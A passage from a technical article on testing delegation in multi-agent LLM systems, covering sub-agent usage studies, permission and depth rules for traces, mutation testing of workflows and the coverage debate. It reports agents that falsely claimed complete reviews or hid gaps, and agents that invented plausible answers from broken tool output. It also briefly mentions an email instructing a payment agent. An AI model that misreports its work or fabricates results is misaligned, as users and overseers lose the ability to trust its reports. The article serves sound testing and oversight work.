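Every model that delegated often was running in Claude Code, so the differences can't be attributed to the models alone. The zero for the GPT models is expected from OpenAI's documentation. The zero for Opus 5 is more surprising, since Anthropic describes it as delegating more readily than earlier models. According to a bug report cited by Smyth and colleagues, the version of Claude Code in their study included an instruction, for Opus 5 only, not to use sub-agents unless the user requested them. If that's correct, one line in the program's hidden instructions was enough to stop delegation. A tester should therefore record the program's version along with the model's.

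### Does delegation make the final report less reliable?

The researchers also tested how delegation affects the result. They ran six models (the three Claude models and the three GPT models) on the same five tasks, with 20 runs for each combination of model, task and condition. They instructed the agent to use sub-agents for substantial parts of the work in half of the 1,200 runs, and to do everything itself in the other half. Every agent complied, so a direct instruction reliably makes agents use sub-agents in a test, but it doesn't show when a model would start them unprompted.

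Ordinary code measured how much the agents had read. It counted a file as touched if a tool call by the main agent or a sub-agent returned at least one line unique to that file. If a run missed any file, another model compared the final report with the list of missed files. The researchers call a report misleading if it falsely claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

| Measure | Sub-agents prohibited | Sub-agents required |
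|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews that missed at least one file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of those incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that sub-agents increase coverage but don't improve honesty. The last row supports this, but its two percentages are easy to misread because they apply to different numbers of reviews. They correspond to about 276 misleading reports without sub-agents and 183 with them. Agents that delegated gave misleading reports in 31% of all runs, compared with 46% for agents that didn't, mainly because they completed more of the reviews.

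With sub-agents, however, the incomplete reviews were harder to recognize. Only 12 reports admitted that the review had missed something, compared with 66 without sub-agents. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose mostly among the Claude models, from 65% to 88%. For the GPT models it was already 95% without sub-agents, so delegation can't be the main cause of their misleading reports. For Sonnet 5, even the number of misleading reports rose slightly, from 45 to 48.

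One possible reason is that the main agent normally receives only each sub-agent's final message. If a sub-agent skips ten files and reports that it has finished, the main agent may repeat the claim without knowing about the gap. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on claims from sub-agents without checking them. But the experiment doesn't establish that this was the cause. Delegation may also have helped the main agent finish reviews that it would otherwise have honestly reported as incomplete, which would raise the share of misleading reports among the reviews left unfinished.

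The rates may not apply to other work. The researchers developed the five tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they made the collections large and complicated because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. The method may be more useful to testers. The programs stored the sub-agents' activity separately, so the researchers had to collect those records and add them to the main trace. A tester who skips this step would miss what the sub-agents read and any unauthorized tool use.

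### Rules for every trace

Without a fixed list of delegations, a tester can still check rules that should hold in every run. The trace of a run with sub-agents forms a tree, with the main agent at depth 0, the sub-agents it starts at depth 1, and so on. Let `p(x)` be the agent that started sub-agent `x`, and `P(x)` the set of actions that `x` can actually take.

| Rule | What the trace needs to record |
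|---|---|
| `depth(x) ≤ D` for every sub-agent | which agent started each sub-agent |
| at most `K` sub-agents run at once, and at most `N` in total | when each one started and ended |
| `P(x) ⊆ P(p(x))`, so no sub-agent gains permissions | the permissions in force during the run |
| every action is one that the user may take and has authorized | the user, the task's limits and each call's arguments |
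| no sub-agent keeps running after its parent has been shut down | when the parent and the sub-agent ended |

Programs differ in how they count and enforce depth. OpenAI's *Subagents* puts the main session at depth 0, and the default limit is 1, according to Vaughan (2026) in *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation*. Codex sub-agents therefore can't start others unless the developer raises the limit, whereas Anthropic's default allows three layers. At the last permitted level, OpenClaw removes the tools for starting sub-agents. The written rules of Grida, another software project, require the program to return an error to an agent that goes past the limit and recommend a limit of five.

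A live model may seldom reach the depth limit, so thousands of runs could stay within it without testing the code that enforces it. A scripted test is better. With a limit of 3, the script should start a sub-agent at depth 3 and check that it runs, then try to start one at depth 4 and check that it doesn't. This would also catch a program that mistakenly counts the main agent as the first layer.

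Limits on the number of sub-agents need similar care. OpenClaw allows each agent five active sub-agents by default. If a system combined such a limit with a depth of three, one request could have 155 sub-agents running at once (5 + 25 + 125). Anthropic's limit of 20 applies to the whole tree, but only to sub-agents running at the same time, so an agent could start 20, wait for them to finish and start 20 more. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, points out that Anthropic's library has no spending limit by default. A tester who wants to limit the total has to set a spending limit or count the sub-agents in the trace.

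If no sub-agent has more permissions than the agent that started it, then no agent in the tree has more than the main agent. A tester can therefore compare each sub-agent with only the agent that started it, however deep the tree is. The comparison has to use the permissions in force, not those in the sub-agent's definition, because Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode can override the definition.

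This rule suits sub-agents whose parent has broad access. It doesn't suit handoffs, for the same reason that triage would fail it, so in those workflows the tester has to compare each action with what the user may do. The rule also doesn't prevent a sub-agent from having too much access. A sub-agent that only needs to read one folder could do a lot of damage if it inherits its parent's right to delete files. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists such over-broad authority as a separate threat and requires cryptographic proof that the authority at each hop comes from a person's grant.

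Some credentials prevent gains in permission. *DelegateGuard* (2026) mentions macaroons, digital tokens that an agent can restrict further before passing them on. The orchestrator in the invoice example could give the finance agent a read-only token, and the payment service would reject the payment regardless of the instructions in the email. A tester would still need to check that the orchestrator adds the restriction and that the service enforces it.

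*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that checking permissions only at the start isn't enough for long chains of delegation, because a permission may be withdrawn while sub-agents are still working. To test this, a developer can start a slow sub-agent, withdraw its access to a tool and check that its next call to that tool fails. The developer can also stop the main agent partway through to see whether its sub-agents stop too or keep running with nobody in charge.

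A run that starts no sub-agents passes all these rules without testing them, just as a restricted-tool test passes if the target agent never runs. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, every unprompted run with Opus 5 would pass this way. The results should therefore state how many runs started sub-agents, how deep the delegation trees went and which limits the scripted tests reached.

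## Does a test suite that covers every delegation edge find more faults?

Developers mostly want tests that fail when an edge breaks, but coverage only measures which edges the tests use. Mutation testing directly measures whether a suite detects faults. A tool creates a mutant, which is a copy of the program with one deliberate fault, and runs the same tests on both versions. If the results differ, the suite has detected the mutant. A suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects.

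Some mutants behave the same as the original program. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up from zero and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" doesn't affect the loop's behavior, so no test can detect the change. Researchers try to leave such mutants out of the score, but it's hard to tell them apart from faults that the tests missed.

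### Fourteen ways to break a workflow

Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied mutation testing to the same ten workflows that they had used to study coverage. They planted faults in the extracted description of each workflow, using 14 kinds of change in four families:

| Family | Faults | Mutants run |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | remove an edge, redirect it, reverse it, or add a new one | 292 |
| Tools | take a tool away from an agent, swap it for another, rename it, or make it return an error or malformed output | 345 |
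| Restrictions | allow a forbidden tool, forbid an allowed one, or delete a restriction without allowing the tool | 315 |
| Agents and instructions | remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, or clear one agent's instructions | 132 |

These changes produced 1,873 mutants. The researchers limited how many of each kind they ran per workflow, which left 1,084. Testing them took 29,601 agent runs, all on gpt-4.1-mini.

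The study has three criteria for detecting a mutant:

| Criterion | A test detects the mutant if |
|---|---|
| Coordination | the set of tools called, delegations made or restricted-access events changes |
| Task outcome | the agent completes the task in one version but not the other, or the sequence of steps changes |
| Forbidden call | the mutant successfully calls a tool that the original forbids |

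The researchers ran each test three times on each version. A test detects a mutant if at least two of the three mutant runs differ from the majority result on the original.

### Deleting the edge from triage to FAQ

One of the airline workflow's 35 mutants lacks the edge from triage to the FAQ agent. These three opening messages show which tests would notice:

| Message | Original | Mutant | Detected? |
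|---|---|---|---|
| "How big can my bag be?" | triage hands off to FAQ, which looks up the answer | triage can't hand the question to FAQ | Yes |
| "What meals do you serve on board?" | triage hands off to FAQ, which hands back | triage can't hand the question to FAQ | Yes |
| "I'd like to change my seat." | triage hands off to seat-booking | triage hands off to seat-booking | No |

When the researchers ran this mutant, the triage agent reported that no FAQ agent was available. The delegation and the lookup disappeared from the trace, and the agents no longer completed the task, so the mutant met the first two criteria. It didn't meet the third, because deleting this edge doesn't let any agent call a forbidden tool.

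An end-to-end suite that tests only seat changes would miss the fault. Even a suite that includes the baggage question could miss it if triage's model answered from general knowledge. The reply might give a believable size limit that isn't the airline's. A test that checks only for a sensible answer would then pass, though the trace would still show that the handoff and lookup were missing.

The task-outcome criterion would also catch this case, but only because it includes the sequence of steps. The study doesn't report how many mutants could have been detected from the final answer alone. Ordinary end-to-end tests often check only the final answer, so they would probably detect fewer mutants than the study's outcome figures suggest.

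### What each suite detected

The researchers compared four suites, all drawn from the workflows' 403 obligations. The full suite has a test for every obligation. The developer suite imitates quick checks by testing agents within two delegations of the entry agent, along with their allowed tools. The end-to-end suite has one test to reach each agent and one tool call for each agent that has tools. The random suite is a 10% sample of the obligations.

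| Suite | Delegation | Tools | Restrictions | Agents | All, by coordination | All, by task outcome | Forbidden calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Developer | 66.5% | 92.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| End-to-end | 52.7% | 66.7% | 46.2% | 59.0% | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random | 42.0% | 62.7% | 41.2% | 47.0% | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |

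The four family columns use the coordination criterion.

The full suite was guaranteed a perfect score, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge, because the scores count only mutants that this suite detected. It detected 983 of all 1,084 mutants (91%) by coordination and 1,010 (93%) by task outcome. Some of the undetected mutants may have behaved just like the original, but the study doesn't establish how many.

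The suites also differ in size. The full suite has 403 tests, the end-to-end suite has at most 98, and the random suite has about 40. Much of the full suite's advantage could come from its size. The random suite detected almost half of the detectable mutants with about a tenth as many tests as the full suite. That doesn't show that random selection is better, because later tests in any suite usually find fewer new faults than earlier ones.

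None of the four suites consists only of delegation tests, so the study can't show what edge coverage adds by itself. The results for deleted edges are the closest evidence. Of 39 detectable deletions, the developer suite found 30, and the end-to-end and random suites found 22 each.

The end-to-end suite detected only 56% of the deleted edges, which is surprisingly low. It has a test for every agent, and in all ten workflows each agent except the entry agent has only one incoming edge. A test that starts at the entry agent and reaches its target must therefore use that edge, and should detect its deletion. Perhaps many of the tests never reached their targets. Some may also have started directly at the target agent, which the researchers' earlier test format allows. That would explain why the suite detected all 38 removed agents but missed so many deleted edges.

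The case for targeted tests is strongest for forbidden calls. The smaller suites missed between 44% and 60% of the mutants that could make a forbidden call, probably because ordinary requests rarely give an agent a reason to use a tool outside its job. For each forbidden pair of agent and tool, the full suite has a message that tempts the agent to use the tool.

Those messages worked much better here than in the earlier study. When a mutant allowed a forbidden tool, at least one test led to a successful call in 116 of 126 cases, whereas agents in the earlier study attempted the forbidden call for only 9% of pairs. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but adding a tool to an agent's allowed list may make the model much more likely to use it.

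The smaller suites detected deleted restrictions least often of all the faults, at 19% to 28%. The researchers attribute this to agents seldom using their new access. But by their definition, deleting a restriction gives the agent no new access, because it still can't call the tool until somebody also allows it. Missing this fault is therefore less worrying than missing one that lets an agent use a new tool.

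Without a live test, comparing the old and new graphs would reveal 11 of the 14 kinds of change, which account for 910 of the 1,084 mutants. Live tests are more useful for the other three kinds (faulty tools, swapped instructions and cleared instructions), which leave the graph unchanged.

### How many detections were due to chance?

If a model's behavior varies enough between runs, a test can appear to detect a fault in a workflow that nobody has changed. A tester can measure this by treating an unchanged copy as a mutant and counting how often the suite "detects" it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh write that they report the remaining rate of chance detections, but the paper gives no figure.

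A simple calculation shows how large the problem could be. Suppose a message makes the model take an edge with probability `p` on each run, and nothing else varies. The chance that the model takes the edge in at least two of three runs is:

`q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)`

A false detection happens when the original and an identical copy have different majority results, which has probability `2q(1 − q)`.

| Chance of taking the edge on each run | False detection by one test | By at least one of ten such tests |
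|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 5% | 43% |
| 70% | 34% | 98% |

The last column assumes that the tests are independent. A larger suite has more chances to raise a false alarm, and in this study each false alarm counts as a success. If only the full suite has the test that raised the alarm, the mutant also counts as a miss for the smaller suites. Chance could therefore make the gap between suites look bigger than it is.

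The researchers also saved the original's results and reused them for every mutant of the same workflow. If the original behaved unusually in two of its three runs, the same test could falsely detect many mutants. A smaller pilot gave the same ranking of the suites, but it doesn't rule out this bias, because the full suite would have the same advantage in the pilot.

The deletion results raise some concern because the full suite detected 39 of 40 deletions, even though generated messages in the earlier study reached only 31 of 41 delegation edges. Deleting an edge that no test uses should seldom change a trace. The later study ran every test connected to the deleted edge, so some of those tests may have used edges that the earlier messages missed. Chance may account for other detections, and running the tests on unchanged copies would help show how many.

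Three repeats can also miss real faults. Bhardwaj describes a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly before its provider updates the model and only 71% afterward. If every message had those success rates, the majority result of three runs on any one message would change only about 21% of the time. Three runs are enough to detect that a reliable edge has vanished, but too few to detect that a model has started to use it less often. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario.

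### Faults that a covered edge can hide

A test can reach the right agent, and that agent can call the right tool, yet the test can still pass when the answer is wrong. Kahani and Bagherzadeh showed this in their earlier coverage paper by breaking both of the airline's tools. The tools returned an internal error in one version and malformed output in the other, and the researchers generated a test for each tool in each version.

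A test passed if the agent tried the tool, the run didn't crash, the agent gave a substantial reply, and the reply didn't expose the raw error. All four tests passed. When the tools returned an error, the agents acknowledged a technical problem. When the output was malformed, an agent sometimes turned it into plausible-looking content, and the test still passed.

The second result is worse for customers, because a customer who gets an invented size limit may arrive at the airport with the wrong bag. If the agent says the baggage lookup has failed, the customer can ask again later. A better test would require the agent to report a failed lookup. When the tool works, the test could compare the reply with the tool's stock answer. The experiment had only four tests, so it shows that these checks can miss an invented answer but not how often they do.

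The mutation study's task-outcome criterion has a similar weakness. It considers only whether a reply completes the task, so an invented answer can look the same as a correct one if the steps don't change. By this criterion, the full suite detected three of the airline's four faulty-tool mutants and 62 of 80 across all workflows. It is unclear how many of the 18 undetected mutants involved invented answers.

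The 14 kinds of change also leave out many faults that matter for delegation. None of them damages the conversation passed along an edge, so the study can't measure whether a suite would detect a firm requirement turning into a caveat. None of them breaks a function attached to a handoff either. A mutant might add the direct edge from FAQ to seat-booking, and a test would fail as soon as a run used the new edge, but no test would check for the missing flight number.

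The comparison favors structural tests because the faults and the tests come from the same graph. The full suite has tests aimed at most of the elements that a mutant can change. Real faults are more varied, and most of the reported bugs that the developers of APSIS classified weren't visible in the graph's connections alone.

### The older dispute over code coverage

Researchers have long disagreed about whether high coverage makes ordinary software tests better at finding faults. Larger suites tend to cover more code and also find more faults, so coverage and fault detection could rise together even if coverage itself contributed little.

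Inozemtseva and Holmes tried to separate these effects in five large Java programs. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. For each suite, they measured three kinds of code coverage and the share of mutants it detected. Then they calculated how closely a ranking by coverage matched a ranking by mutants detected, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

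The correlation between coverage and fault detection was usually strong when the researchers ignored suite size, but it weakened when they compared suites of the same size. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and the kind of coverage. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple ones. The researchers concluded that coverage is useful for finding undertested code but is a poor quality target.

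Chen, Gopinath and colleagues contest this method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), which Holmes also co-wrote. They argue that developers write tests for a purpose, such as checking a new feature or reproducing a bug, so the size of the suite follows from those choices rather than being set in advance and filled with random tests. Holding size fixed also removes much of the variation in coverage that a study is trying to explain.

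Their statistical objection is that a correlation can look weak simply because nearly every suite finds the fault. In one of their examples, 23 of 6,068 tests detect a particular bug. A suite made of a random tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23. Because so few suites miss the bug, the highest possible correlation is about 0.56, even for a perfect predictor. This objection applies most directly to a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, in which each suite either found a real bug or missed it. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of mutants detected, so this limit doesn't apply to their figures in the same way.

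Chen, Gopinath and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 231 real bugs. They built suites by adding one test at a time, keeping a test only if it increased coverage. These suites found more bugs than random suites of the same size. They also did at least as well as suites chosen to detect mutants, until there was no new code left to cover. The best approach overall was to select tests for coverage first and then for undetected mutants.

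### Recent evidence from tests written by language models

More recent studies don't settle the dispute. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined more than 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for Java code. They found little evidence that suite size explained the link between coverage and finding bugs. Coverage was useful for comparing models only when the code given to the model was correct and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes. It was unreliable when that code might already contain the bug.

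Mutation testing also treats the original workflow as correct. A suite generated from the airline's graph might catch it if someone later deleted the edge from triage to FAQ. But if the developer left that edge out from the start, the generator wouldn't write a test for it.

Coverage also stops being informative when every suite's coverage is high. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most suites covered nearly all the code, and line coverage had a correlation of only 0.11 with the mutation score. The airline workflow has only four delegation edges, so many different suites could reach 100% edge coverage with a few well-chosen messages.

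*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measured how much of a programming task's prompt a test suite covers, and found that higher coverage helped mainly in small suites. Among suites of three tests, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the chance of finding a fault by seven to nine percentage points, depending on the model used to measure coverage. The benefit disappeared in larger suites, which already found most faults.

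Evidence from released software is also mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarizes two studies by Kochhar and colleagues. One found a moderate link between coverage and test effectiveness in one large system and a strong link in another. The other examined 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant link between a project's coverage and the number of bugs reported after release. That number also depends on how many people use the software and report problems, so it is a rough measure of test quality.

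### What would a fair comparison look like?

The agent results don't support either side of the dispute, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh compared suites of very different sizes. The results are consistent with a narrower claim, which Inozemtseva and Holmes also accept, that coverage can show which parts of a program the tests miss. It is still unknown whether covering every delegation edge finds more faults than spending the same money on other tests.

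Researchers could test this by comparing four suites with the same budget for model calls. One would aim to cover every delegation edge, another would aim to reach every agent, a third would use randomly chosen customer messages, and a fourth would be written by developers who hadn't seen the graph. In the airline workflow, most customer messages might be about seats, so the random suite could use the same edge many times and never test the FAQ agent. The edge-based suite would reach the FAQ agent, but it might test seat changes only once and miss an error that appears with certain seat numbers.

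The researchers should also report how many edges each suite exercised. The mutation study assigns a test to each obligation but doesn't report how many of those tests exercised their obligation. Without that information, a weak result could mean either that edge coverage doesn't help or that the suite didn't cover every edge.

The faults should come from somewhere other than the graph. Bugs that developers have fixed would be a good source, since each fix leaves a version with the fault and a version without it. Researchers could also plant faults in message filters, attached functions and agent descriptions. They should decide which faults count before running any of the suites, so that no suite gets a perfect score by definition.

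Finally, each suite should run on unchanged copies as often as on faulty ones. If a suite detects 70% of the faults but also raises an alarm on 30% of the unchanged copies, it may be less useful than one that detects 60% and almost never raises a false alarm. All suites also need the same checks on the final answer. Otherwise, a suite could find more faults because its answer checks are better, even if its choice of edges made no difference.
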